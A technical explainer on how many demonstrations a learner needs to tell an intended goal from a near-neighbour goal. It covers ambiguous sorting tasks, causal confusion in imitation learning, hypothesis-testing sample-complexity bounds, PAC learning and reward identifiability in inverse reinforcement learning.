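# When Finite Demonstrations Identify the Intended Goal Rather Than a Near Neighbour

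## What does it mean for demonstrations to identify a goal?

Learning from demonstrations means learning a task by watching someone do it, as an apprentice learns from a carpenter or a driving program learns from recordings of human drivers. The learner has to infer the demonstrator's goal from their behaviour, and several goals usually fit the same behaviour. Whether the demonstrations show which goal is the right one is a statistical question with a fairly exact answer once the terms are clear.

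Suppose someone is sorting sentences into two groups, X and Y, and shows a learner two of them:

- "The duck is in the canyon" gets an X.
- "The judge is in the museum" gets a Y.

Suppose someone sorts sentences by the rule "X if the sentence mentions an animal, Y otherwise". From the examples so far, the learner could just as well conclude that X is for sentences that mention an outdoor place. Adding "The bear is in the meadow" (X) doesn't help, because both rules label it X. Adding "The duck is in the museum" (X) does help, because the outdoor rule would label it Y. The task is slightly altered from AmbiBench, a set of deliberately ambiguous sorting tasks that Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) gave to both people and language models in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*.

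The *goal* is what the demonstrator wants done. Here it is a rule for sorting. For a robot it is more often a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each state or action, on the assumption that the demonstrator tries to maximise the total over time. A *demonstration* is one observed case of the demonstrator's behaviour, such as a sentence with its letter, or a sequence of states and actions. The *candidate goals* are the ones the learner considers possible before seeing any demonstrations. The example has two, and real problems usually have far more. A learner whose candidates do not include the animal rule will never learn it, however good the demonstrations are.

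The *disagreement rate* of two goals, *p*, is the share of demonstration inputs on which they require different behaviour. It depends on the inputs as well as the goals. Tamkin and colleagues choose the subject and place of each sentence independently, with even odds, so the animal rule and the outdoor rule disagree on half of all sentences, and a handful of examples will nearly always distinguish them. In a more lifelike source, 49% of the sentences might put an animal outdoors, 49% a person indoors, 1% an animal indoors and 1% a person outdoors. The rules are the same, but *p* is now only 0.02. This makes the outdoor rule a *near neighbour* of the animal rule, meaning a candidate goal that is not the intended one but leads to almost the same demonstrations.

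The learner can be a person, a language model or a reward-learning algorithm, which takes in behaviour and returns a reward function that would explain it. A language model can learn a task through training, or from examples in its prompt with no change to its weights (*in-context learning*). Either way, it may face *underspecification*, where the data or instructions fit several solutions that behave differently elsewhere. Although these learners work very differently, none of them can use the demonstrations to choose between two goals if nothing in the demonstrations separates them. The choice must depend on something else, such as the learner's earlier experience or a built-in preference for some kinds of rule.

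### Near in what sense?

Under the definition above, two goals are near when their demonstrations are alike. Goals can also be near in their descriptions or in the consequences of acting on them, and two goals can be near in one of these three ways but not in another.

The similarity of two goals' descriptions doesn't determine how easily examples can distinguish them. One AmbiBench instruction asks for an X if the sentence "contains a proper noun", and another asks for an X if it "does not contain a proper noun". These instructions give opposite letters on every sentence, so *p* is 1 and a single example from a reliable sorter decides between them. The animal rule and the outdoor rule are described very differently, yet they give the same letter 98% of the time in the lopsided source.

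A goal's consequences matter more than how closely it matches the intended goal in the demonstrations, because a near match can still do a lot of damage. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a hypothetical neural network that learns to drive by copying recorded drivers. Its camera view includes a dashboard light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. "Brake for the pedestrian" and "brake when the brake light is on" are then near neighbours. In the recordings, they should call for different actions only at the instant when braking starts or stops. On the road, the light comes on only once the car is braking, so a car that waits for the light never starts to brake and hits the pedestrian.

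The pattern in the dashboard thought experiment also appears in measurements. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained two driving networks of identical design and gave one of them the car's recent path as an extra input. That network better predicted demonstrations it had not trained on, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 against 0.99. But it drove worse, averaging 6.5 collisions against 3.4, and 2.9 interventions against 1.3. The collision figures vary widely, so their exact ratio is not reliable. De Haan and colleagues found something similar in the video game Pong. When they printed the player's previous action on the screen, the copying program predicted held-out demonstrations better but scored worse when it played.

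Held-out demonstrations come from the same source as the training ones, so a test on them measures nearness only in the first sense, and a system that has learned the brake-light rule can still score well. Researchers have known about this failure for years but have not eliminated it. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, review the known cases, including driving programs that can see the car's speed and learn that a stopped car stays stopped. They report that each case has so far needed either its own fix or the labour-intensive remedy of querying the expert during operation, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one case works on another.

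Behaviour can also differ a lot without changing the result that matters. Two drivers who take different streets to the same address choose differently at every corner, but the difference doesn't matter to the passenger.

### Unlimited demonstrations and the ones at hand

People often confuse two questions about the sorter: whether an unlimited supply of sorted sentences would single out the animal rule, and whether the sentences the learner actually has do.

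The first question is about *identifiability*, a term that Koopmans (1949) introduced to economics in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*. Koopmans supposes that the observer knows the exact probability distribution of the observations, which is more than any finite sample can provide, and asks what would still be undecided. In his first example, an observer records the price and quantity of one good over many periods. Each record is the point where a demand line crosses a supply line, and both lines shift at random from one period to the next. The observer wants to know the slopes of the lines, but the crossing points fit any pair of slopes equally well. Koopmans imagines a prankster who adds two thirds of the true demand equation to one third of the true supply equation and presents the result as demand. Every data point satisfies the fake equation because it satisfies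 both of the true ones. As long as the fake slopes have plausible signs, no amount of market data will reveal the substitution.

Observing a different kind of data can identify the demand line. Suppose the good is a crop, so that rainfall affects supply but has no direct effect on demand, and the observer also records rainfall. Any false demand equation with some supply mixed into it now contains a rainfall term, which the true demand equation does not have. The demand line can therefore be identified, provided that rain really does affect supply, but the supply line still cannot. Manski (2022) makes the general point in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* that statistical problems shrink as observations accumulate, whereas identification problems can be reduced only by stronger assumptions or new kinds of data.

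For the sentences, identifiability depends on whether *p* is zero. If 2% of the inputs separate the two rules, an unlimited supply will contain plenty of ducks in museums, and the animal rule is identifiable against the outdoor rule. If the source never puts an animal indoors or a person outdoors, the learner can't distinguish the rules any better after a million sentences than after the first two. Identifiability therefore depends on the goal, the set of candidates, and the source of inputs, and changing the source can create or destroy it.

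The second question is about *sample complexity*, the number of demonstrations needed to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability. Even if a goal is identifiable, a particular batch of demonstrations may not identify it. At *p* = 0.02, a batch of 50 sentences has a 0.98^50, or about 36%, chance of containing no separating case. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) writes sample complexity as m(ε, δ). With at least that many demonstrations, the learner reaches accuracy ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for any input distribution and any demonstrator in the known class. The δ allows for unlucky batches like this one. The ε allows for a learner that ends up slightly wrong, which means the learner may settle on a near neighbour. If accuracy means the share of sentences sorted correctly, a learner that may be wrong on 5% of them can adopt the outdoor rule, which is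 wrong on only 2%, so singling out the animal rule requires an ε below *p*.

Research on *inverse reinforcement learning*, the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour, separates the two questions in the same way. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats finite data as a separate problem, in which the learner has to estimate how often the expert visits each state and takes each action. The paper bounds how much worse the resulting behaviour can be than in the idealised problem. Even in the idealised problem, with infinite data, several reward functions can fit equally well, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

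### More than one sorter

So far all the demonstrations have come from one person with one goal. Often they come from many people, and the learner does not know who produced which. The result is a *mixture*: a distribution that arises by first drawing one of several sources at random and then drawing data from that source. The sources are the *components*, and the chances of drawing them are the mixing weights. With weights *w* and components numbered by *m*, the probability of an observation *x* is

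$$p(x)=\sum_m w_m\,p(x\mid m).$$

Suppose 70% of the sorters in an office follow the animal rule, 30% follow the outdoor rule, and each sentence goes to a sorter chosen at random. "The duck is in the museum" then gets an X with probability 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The pile as a whole looks as if someone sorted it at random, even though every sorter follows a fixed rule.

Pooled data can even reverse a relationship. Sood and Shah (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, give a toy example in which patients on more insulin have higher blood sugar overall but lower blood sugar within each type of diabetes. Like Koopmans, they separate identification, which is whether the true distribution determines the weights and the components (apart from the components' order), from estimation, which is how to recover them from a finite sample.

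The difficulty of that recovery depends on *separation*, the distance between two components measured in units of the noise within a component. Sood and Shah mention that Pearson modelled a population of crabs as a mixture of two bell curves in 1894. If two such groups averaged 20 and 24 millimetres, with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre within each group, the separation would be 4 and a chart of the measurements would clearly show two humps. With a standard deviation of 10 millimetres, the separation would be 0.4 and the chart would show only one.

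### Putting numbers on the difference

A single sorter who gets three in ten of the awkward sentences wrong would produce the same 70% rate of X's for ducks in museums as the divided office. Errors also weaken the evidence from a single demonstration. As Manski notes, data refute a hypothesis only when they could not occur if it were true. An X on "The duck is in the museum" therefore eliminates the outdoor rule only if the sorter never errs. Otherwise it makes the rule less likely, and the learner needs a way to work out by how much.

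Take a sorter who writes the intended letter 90% of the time. On "The duck is in the museum", the animal rule gives X with probability 0.9 and Y with probability 0.1, and the outdoor rule gives the reverse. Call these two distributions *P* and *Q*. The *total variation distance* between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. For outcomes that one can list, it is half the sum of the absolute differences:

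$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_A|P(A)-Q(A)|=\tfrac12\sum_x|P(x)-Q(x)|.$$

Here the total variation distance (TV) is ½(0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcome. According to *Total Variation Distance and Kullback-Liebler Divergence* (Nobel, 2023), if a learner has to say which of two distributions produced an observation, the probabilities of the two possible mistakes add up to at least 1 − TV. That minimum is 0.2 here, and the learner can achieve it by trusting the letter, which is wrong one time in ten under either rule.

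The *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* measures evidence. It is the average log-likelihood ratio that one observation gives for the true distribution over the other:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

An X multiplies the odds in favour of the animal rule by nine, and a Y divides them by nine. If the animal rule is true, the average change in the natural log of the odds is 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20, or about 1.76. The divergence from *P* to *Q* generally differs from the divergence from *Q* to *P*. The divergence from *P* to *Q* is infinite when an outcome is possible under *P* but impossible under *Q*, as with the sorter who never errs.

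Both figures are for a sentence on which the rules disagree. On all other sentences, the rules predict the same letters, so both measures are zero. The values for a random demonstration from the lopsided source are therefore averages over the inputs. The chain rule for KL divergence, which *The Matching Number Characterizes the Query Complexity of Edge Counting* (2026) sets out for discrete outcomes, justifies this averaging when the inputs have the same distribution under both goals. The total variation distance is 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016, and the KL divergence is 0.02 × 1.76, or about 0.035.

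Unlike total variation, KL divergence adds up over independent observations, so a hundred demonstrations provide a hundred times as much evidence as one. The two measures can also disagree about which pair of goals is closer. Nobel compares a fair coin with one that lands heads 55% of the time. The total variation distance between the coins is 0.05, about three times the distance between the two sorting rules, but the KL divergence, with the fair coin as the true one, is only about 0.005. A small difference on every toss provides less evidence than a large difference on one sentence in fifty, and it takes about seven tosses to provide as much evidence as a single sorted sentence does on average.

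## How many demonstrations does it take to rule out a near neighbour?

The number depends mostly on how often the source produces a sentence that separates the goals, and much less on how many rival goals there are. The easiest case to calculate has three conditions. The learner knows both candidate rules in advance, the sentences arrive at random and independently of one another, and the sorter never makes a mistake. (A teacher who picks "The duck is in the museum" on purpose needs only that one sentence.)

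### A sorter who never errs

One separating sentence eliminates the outdoor rule, so the rule survives a batch only if the batch contains no such sentence. Each sentence fails to separate the rules with probability 1 − *p*, so the outdoor rule survives *n* demonstrations with probability

$$(1-p)^n.$$

When a demonstration has a 10% chance (*p*) of separating the intended goal from its neighbour, it takes 29 demonstrations to bring the chance of seeing no separating one below 5%. When *p* is 1%, it takes 299. For small *p* the count is close to 3/*p*, so a neighbour that is ten times nearer takes about ten times as many demonstrations. The first separating demonstration arrives after 1/*p* demonstrations on average, which is 100 at *p* = 1%, but it can arrive much later, so getting below 5% takes another 199.

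A learner left with two rules can still guess. If both rules were equally likely at the start, the guess is wrong half the time, so the overall chance of a wrong answer is ½(1 − *p*)^*n*. By this more lenient standard, 230 demonstrations are enough to reduce the chance of error to 5% when *p* = 1%.

### A sorter who sometimes errs

Elimination stops working once the sorter makes mistakes. If the sorter writes the intended letter 90% of the time, a learner who discards every rule that a demonstration contradicts will soon discard the animal rule too, since the chance that 50 demonstrations all match it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

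The learner has to weigh the evidence instead. Each separating sentence multiplies or divides the odds by nine, so if *a* of them have the letter that the animal rule requires and *b* have the other letter, the likelihood ratio for the whole batch is 9^(*a* − *b*).

The *likelihood-ratio test* chooses the animal rule when this ratio is above a threshold. The threshold is 1 when the prior odds are equal and higher when they favour the neighbour. With a threshold of 1, the test is a majority vote among the separating sentences, with a coin toss to break ties. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, credit Neyman and Pearson with proving that no other test has a lower probability of error.

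To find how often this best test fails, let *P*ₙ and *Q*ₙ be the distributions of a whole batch under the two rules. For each possible batch, the test chooses the rule that makes the batch more likely, so it is wrong with the smaller of the two probabilities. The smaller of two numbers is never more than the square root of their product, which gives

$$\text{error}=\tfrac12\sum_{\text{batches}}\min(P_n,Q_n)\;\le\;\tfrac12\sum_{\text{batches}}\sqrt{P_nQ_n}=\tfrac12\Big(\sum_x\sqrt{P(x)Q(x)}\Big)^n.$$

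The last step uses independence, which turns the sum over batches into a product of *n* identical sums, one per demonstration. Sentences on which the rules agree contribute 1 − *p* to each sum. Separating sentences contribute *p* × 2√(0.9 × 0.1), which is 0.6*p*. The total is 1 − 0.4*p*, so

$$\text{error}\le\tfrac12(1-0.4p)^n.$$

At *p* = 1%, 575 demonstrations bring this below 5%, against 230 for a sorter who makes no mistakes.

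The figure of 575 is safe but higher than necessary. Computing the majority vote's error exactly, without the square-root step, lowers the requirement to about 380. The bound still shrinks at the best possible exponential rate as the batch grows. *Lower bounds for hypothesis testing based on information theory* proves that no test's error can fall at a faster exponential rate than the Chernoff information, which for these two rules is exactly −ln(1 − 0.4*p*).

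The bound requires far more demonstrations when the sorter makes more mistakes. If the error rate is *r*, the 0.4 in the formula becomes 1 − 2√(*r*(1 − *r*)). At *p* = 1%, the bound requires about 2,760 demonstrations for a sorter who is wrong 30% of the time, and about 11,400 for one who is wrong 40% of the time. At an error rate of 50%, the letters carry no information about the rule.

### Hellinger distance

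The sum of square roots in the derivation measures how much two distributions overlap. Subtracting it from 1 gives the squared *Hellinger distance*:

$$h^2(P,Q)=1-\sum_x\sqrt{P(x)Q(x)}=\tfrac12\sum_x\big(\sqrt{P(x)}-\sqrt{Q(x)}\big)^2.$$

For the two sorting rules, *h*² is *p* when the sorter never errs and 0.4*p* when the sorter errs 10% of the time. According to Pensia and colleagues, telling any two known distributions apart at equal prior odds takes log(1/δ)/*h*² demonstrations, up to a constant factor, where δ is the permitted probability of error. This holds when δ and *h*² are both at most 1/8. Their paper also gave the first such formula for unequal odds.

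Kazemi, Pensia and Jog (2025) narrow the constant in *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints*, with upper and lower bounds that differ by a factor of only four. When the two goals are equally likely at the outset, their result applies to permitted errors of up to 1/32, or about 3.1%. For a permitted error of 3% at *p* = 1%, with the sorter who errs 10% of the time, between 176 and 702 demonstrations are needed.

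Total variation distance is a misleading measure of difficulty here. It puts Nobel's two coins more than six times as far apart as the sorting rules at *p* = 1% with a 10% error rate, yet the coins are harder to tell apart. Their *h*² is about 0.00125, against 0.004 for the rules, and the same bound that requires 575 sentences for the rules requires 1,836 tosses for the coins. When two distributions differ slightly on every observation, *h*² shrinks with the square of the difference, but when they differ sharply on a few observations, it shrinks only in proportion to how rare those observations are. A neighbour that gives the opposite letter on one sentence in a hundred is therefore much easier to exclude than one that makes an X one percentage point more likely on every sentence.

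All of this assumes that the learner knows how often the sorter errs and that the errors are random. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, study what happens when a small share of the data follows neither model. Huber's standard protection caps the weight of each observation so that a few odd ones can't decide the outcome. With this cap, contamination up to about the size of *h*² does little harm. Above that level, a tiny increase in contamination can sharply raise the number of observations needed. For some pairs of distributions, a test designed for slightly less contamination than the data contains is no better than ignoring the data, however many observations it receives.

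For near neighbours, the safe level of contamination is very low. At *p* = 1%, a thousand sentences contain about ten separating ones, and a sorter who errs 10% of the time writes the intended letter on about nine of them. Someone who changes four of those nine letters, which is 0.4% of the demonstrations, leaves an even split that no longer favours either goal.

### Why a cleverer learner does not help

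The likelihood-ratio test is the best test, but a more general argument, Le Cam's *two-point method*, also gives a limit that applies to every learner. *Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026) describes the method, which starts with two possible truths that are far apart but produce nearly the same data. A learner that was accurate under both could reliably tell them apart, which no test can do when the data are so similar.

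The simplest version of the bound appears in *On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds* (2014). Whichever learner one uses, its probability of error under the less favourable of the two truths satisfies

$$\text{worst-case error}\ge\tfrac12\big(1-\mathrm{TV}(P_n,Q_n)\big).$$

If the sorter never errs, the two rules produce the same batches when no separating sentence appears and different batches otherwise, so 1 − TV is exactly (1 − *p*)^*n*. The lower bound on the error is then ½(1 − *p*)^*n*, which the learner who guesses between surviving rules already achieves. At *p* = 1%, 230 demonstrations are necessary and sufficient for a 5% error. *Lecture 11*, from a course on randomised algorithms, proves the underlying inequality for randomised tests too, so randomising doesn't help.

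The lower bound of 230 also holds when the sorter makes mistakes, because a batch without separating sentences is equally likely under both rules whatever the error rate. The true requirement of about 380 lies between this and the upper bound of 575, and all three grow in proportion to 1/*p*.

In harder problems, the total variation distance between whole batches can be difficult to compute. The lecture notes *Information Theoretic Minimax Lower Bounds* replace it with the KL divergence, which simply adds up over independent demonstrations:

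$$\text{worst-case error}\ge\tfrac14\exp\big(-n\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)\big).$$

With a 10% error rate and *p* = 1%, the divergence per demonstration is about 0.0176, and this version gives a minimum of 92 demonstrations. This bound is much weaker than 230, but calculating it requires only the error rate and the divergence for one demonstration.

A learner that starts with a strong bias towards animal rules can get its error rate below 5% with fewer than 230 sentences when the animal rule is the intended one. The same bias makes it do worse when the outdoor rule is intended, which is why the bound concerns the worse of the two cases.

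### A thousand neighbours

Real candidate sets contain more than one wrong rule. Suppose there are *M* neighbours, each of which disagrees with the intended rule on at least a share *p* of the sentences, and the sorter again makes no mistakes. The chance that at least one neighbour survives is no greater than the sum of their individual chances, which is at most

$$M(1-p)^n.$$

This step is the *union bound*. With 1,000 neighbours at *p* = 1%, it takes 986 demonstrations to bring the total below 5%, only 3.3 times as many as for a single neighbour. With a million neighbours, 1,673 are enough.

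Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, use the same argument to show that ln(*M*/δ)/*p* demonstrations are always enough, where *M* is the total number of candidates. This bound grows only with the logarithm of *M*, which keeps it manageable for many large candidate sets, but it can still become impractical. Their example of a finite candidate set is every rule that a C++ program of at most a billion bits can implement. The logarithm of that set's size is about 700 million, so at *p* = 1% the formula gives roughly 70 billion demonstrations.

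| | *p* = 10% | *p* = 1% | *p* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neighbour, no mistakes, 5% chance that it survives | 29 | 299 | 2,995 |
| One neighbour, no mistakes, 5% error at equal odds | 22 | 230 | 2,302 |
| One neighbour, 10% mistakes, 5% error at equal odds (upper bound) | 57 | 575 | 5,756 |
| 1,000 neighbours, no mistakes, 5% chance that any survives (upper bound) | 94 | 986 | 9,899 |

The union bound can be nearly exact or far too high, depending on how the neighbours overlap. Suppose there are 50 neighbours, each matching the animal rule except on a separate 1% of the sentences. The learner has to see a different sentence to rule out each one. The union bound gives 688 demonstrations, and the exact answer is 685. But if the exceptions are nested, with the smallest covering 1% of the sentences, any sentence in the smallest exception rules out every neighbour, so 299 demonstrations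 are enough however many neighbours there are.

When the sorter makes mistakes, the learner can choose the rule with the highest likelihood. The square-root argument shows that a given neighbour matches or overtakes the intended rule with probability at most (1 − 0.4*p*)^*n*. Summing this bound over 1,000 neighbours at *p* = 1% shows that 2,471 demonstrations keep the chance of failure to at most 5%. Whether a factor of ln *M* is necessary again depends on the candidates. *An invitation to the sample complexity of quantum hypothesis testing* (2024) reports that the best general upper and lower bounds for *M* hypotheses still differ by that factor, in both the classical and quantum settings. All of these counts assume that the learner knows what behaviour each candidate predicts, which is not so when it must learn the candidates from the same pile.

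### When neighbours come arbitrarily close

The formulas so far need a smallest *p*, which some candidate sets don't have. One example is the set of rules "X if the sentence mentions an animal and has at most *k* words, otherwise Y", with one rule for every whole number *k*. If the source produces animal sentences of every length, but long ones are increasingly rare, these rules get arbitrarily close to the plain animal rule as *k* grows.

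A long enough animal sentence would eliminate any one of these neighbours. But if the longest animal sentence in a batch has 40 words, every rule with *k* of 40 or more survives, and there are infinitely many. Collecting more sentences raises the cut-off but never removes all the neighbours. For any number *n* of demonstrations fixed in advance, some neighbour has a disagreement rate below 1/(20*n*) and so survives all *n* with probability at least 95%. No finite batch can guarantee exact identification here, even though unlimited demonstrations would identify the animal rule.

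The learner can have a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee, which Valiant introduced in 1984. It allows a probability δ of an unlucky batch and lets the chosen rule get a share ε of new inputs wrong. These two allowances define sample complexity, and Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David argue that a learner who relies on random samples can't avoid either.

This guarantee takes few demonstrations for the length rules. With ε = 1%, consider the rules that disagree with the animal rule on more than 1% of sentences. Their exceptions are nested, so one sufficiently long animal sentence rules out all of them, and 299 demonstrations have at least a 95% chance of including such a sentence. Any rule that survives is wrong on at most 1% of sentences. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David set the geometric version as an exercise, with concentric circles in place of length limits. There are infinitely many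 circles, and they can be arbitrarily close together, but ln(1/δ)/ε examples are enough.

Sometimes no candidate fits the letters perfectly, either because the sorter makes mistakes or because the intended rule is missing from the candidate set. The learner can then aim only to come within ε of the best candidate's error rate. If the best candidate is wrong on 20% of the letters, a learner with ε = 1% may be wrong on 21% and still meet the standard.

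For infinite candidate sets, the usual measure of size is the *VC dimension*, *d*, the largest number of inputs that the candidates can label in every possible combination. When some candidate fits perfectly, the minimum number of demonstrations needed is proportional to (*d* + ln(1/δ))/ε. A learner that picks an arbitrary candidate fitting all the demonstrations may need more. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, prove that a learner can achieve the minimum rate by splitting the demonstrations into three equal blocks, finding a candidate that fits each block, and labelling new inputs by majority vote among the three. The result of the vote need not match any single candidate, so a learner can have the best possible guarantee on its behaviour without settling on one goal.

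## When can no number of demonstrations settle the goal?

No number of demonstrations will separate two goals whose disagreement rate *p* is zero. In the sorting example this happens only when the source of the demonstrations is unhelpful, but for robots and drivers it is normal, because many different reward functions lead to the same behaviour. The learner can also fail to identify the goal because it lacks information about how the demonstrator turns a goal into behaviour, or because the demonstrations show only what is allowed.

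### Different rewards, same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning usually models the demonstrator's surroundings as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the demonstrator takes an action in some state, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ^*t*, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A *policy* gives the action for each state, or the probability of each action. It is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total discounted reward.

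Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) looks for rewards that make the observed policy optimal. A large set of rewards can do this, a problem the paper calls *degeneracy*. In the extreme case, the reward is the same everywhere. Every policy then earns the same total and is optimal, so any behaviour is consistent with a demonstrator who doesn't care what happens. Ng and Russell suggest choosing a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This rules out the constant reward, but the preference for a wide margin comes from the researchers, not the demonstrations.

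Other alternatives are harder to dismiss. *Potential shaping* gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and changes the reward for every move from *s* to *s′*:

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

This works like a loan, which the demonstrator receives on entering a state with high potential and repays on leaving.

Suppose a robot starts in a hall and its trip ends at a charger. From the hall it can go to the charger or the kitchen, and from the kitchen it can go to the charger or stay put. Reaching the charger has a reward of 10, every other move has a reward of 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Suppose also that the kitchen has a potential of 20 and the other two states have a potential of 0.

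| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hall to charger | 10 | 10 |
| Hall to kitchen | 0 | 0.9 × 20 = 18 |
| Stay in kitchen | 0 | 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2 |
| Kitchen to charger | 10 | 10 − 20 = −10 |

The shaped reward gives more for entering the kitchen than for reaching the charger, but the robot's best behaviour is the same under both rewards. Going straight to the charger gives a total of 10 under both. Going through the kitchen gives 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the original reward and 18 − 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the shaped one. Staying in the kitchen forever gives 0 under both, because the shaped reward's endless series of −2s has a discounted sum of −20, and 18 − 0.9 × 20 = 0.

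The same thing happens for any choice of potentials. Along a path of *n* steps, the potentials of the states in between cancel, leaving γ^*n*Φ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀). The first term approaches zero on an endless path, and it is zero at the charger because states that end the trip must have zero potential. The second term depends only on the starting state, so all paths from the hall gain or lose the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

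Mistakes don't reveal the difference either. A *Boltzmann-rational* demonstrator picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so it makes large mistakes less often than small ones. In the hall, the two actions are worth 10 and 9 with or without shaping, so such a robot goes straight to the charger about 73% of the time in both cases. In the kitchen, shaping lowers the value of both actions by 20, which leaves their probabilities unchanged.

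### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function that takes a reward function and returns data. Two rewards are equivalent for that source if they yield the same data, so each source divides the possible rewards into *equivalence classes*. Unlimited data can identify the class that contains the true reward, but not which reward in that class is the true one. Skalse and colleagues work out the classes for demonstrations and for several other kinds of data, including a person's judgments of which of two trajectories (sequences of states and actions) is better.

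| What the learner observes, without limit | Changes to the reward that the data can't reveal |
|---|---|
| The policy of an optimal demonstrator who uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| The policy of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | Potential shaping, and redistribution among an action's possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and any change to moves that can't be reached |
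| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Any change to impossible moves |

*Redistribution* here means moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing their average reward. If a button sends the robot to one of two rooms with equal probability, a reward of 0 for each room has the same average as 500 for one and −500 for the other.

The table implies that a demonstrator who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who doesn't. If reaching the charger were worth 20 instead of 10, an optimal robot would behave as before. A Boltzmann-rational one would go straight there 88% of the time instead of 73%, because a detour would lose twice as much reward. The sorter's mistakes only weakened the evidence, since the sorter erred equally often whatever the rule. Here the frequency of mistakes shows how large the reward is, provided that the learner knows how the demonstrator's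 errors depend on the reward. A learner who didn't know this could explain the 88% just as well by a reward of 10 and a less error-prone robot.

The remaining ambiguity is often harmless. Skalse and colleagues show that most of the data sources they study, including all the demonstrators above, are enough to find an optimal policy for the same environment. Problems start when the learner uses the reward in a different environment. Suppose the button in another building leads to the first room 51% of the time. Pressing it is still worth 0 on average under the first reward, but 0.51 × 500 − 0.49 × 500 = 10 under the second. Numbers larger than 500 can make the gap as large as one likes. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that the learned reward can give any average value to every action whose outcome probabilities have changed, however slightly. This applies only if rewards can depend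 on where an action leads, since rewards that depend on the state and action alone can't be redistributed among the action's outcomes.

### The same reward in a different setting

Changing the setting can also help, because rewards that are equivalent in one setting may not be in another. If the discount factor fell to 0.5, for example, an optimal robot's behaviour would immediately show which of the two rewards from the first table it had. With the original reward, going straight to the charger is still best, worth 10 against 5 for the detour. With the shaped reward, entering the kitchen and staying there for ever is now worth 18 − 0.5 × 4 = 16, so the robot would never reach the charger.

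Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show when this works in general. Their demonstrator maximises the total reward plus λ times the *entropy* of its choices, a measure of how unpredictable they are. Such a demonstrator takes every action at least occasionally. For an observed policy π, one can pick any long-run value *v*(*s*) for each state, and exactly one reward function will match both:

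$$f(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

Here *T* gives the probability of each next state. With *n* states and *k* actions, there are *nk* unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves *n* numbers free, one for each state. With three states and two actions, for example, the demonstrations fix three of the six numbers.

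A second demonstrator with the same reward but a different discount factor or different dynamics provides a second formula for *f*. Equating the two formulas gives *nk* equations in 2*n* unknown state values. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is identifiable up to an added constant if the two settings are *value-distinguishing*, which essentially means that these equations leave only a constant undetermined. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails if shaping the reward one way for the first setting and another way for the second can give the same result.

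This condition is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) replace it with an equivalent test on the rank of a matrix and prove that passing the test is necessary as well as sufficient. They also show that changing only the discount factor is not always enough. The robot's case fails their test. Demonstrations under two discount factors can distinguish the original reward from the shaped one, but they can't show whether both moves out of the hall carry a bonus of 100. The robot always leaves the hall exactly once, so the bonus doesn't affect its behaviour.

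Rolland and colleagues prove that some ambiguity about the goal remains, however many demonstrators the learner watches, whenever the state includes a variable that changes independently of everything else, such as the weather in some models. A bonus for every rainy day would never change what anyone does, so behaviour can't show whether the bonus exists. This matters only if the learner later gains some influence over the weather.

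Even when two settings identify the reward, it may be hard to estimate accurately. Cao and colleagues point out that if the equations nearly leave extra freedom, small errors in the estimated policies turn into large errors in the reward. The choice of environments therefore affects how many demonstrations the learner needs.

One environment can be enough if the demonstrator acts for a fixed number of steps. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies deterministic environments, where each action has one possible outcome. The demonstrator again values entropy and starts from a fixed state. The probability of each path is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so a path that is 2.7 times as common as another has a total about one unit higher. The learner can use these frequencies to work out the differences between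 totals, and then has to divide the totals among individual actions.

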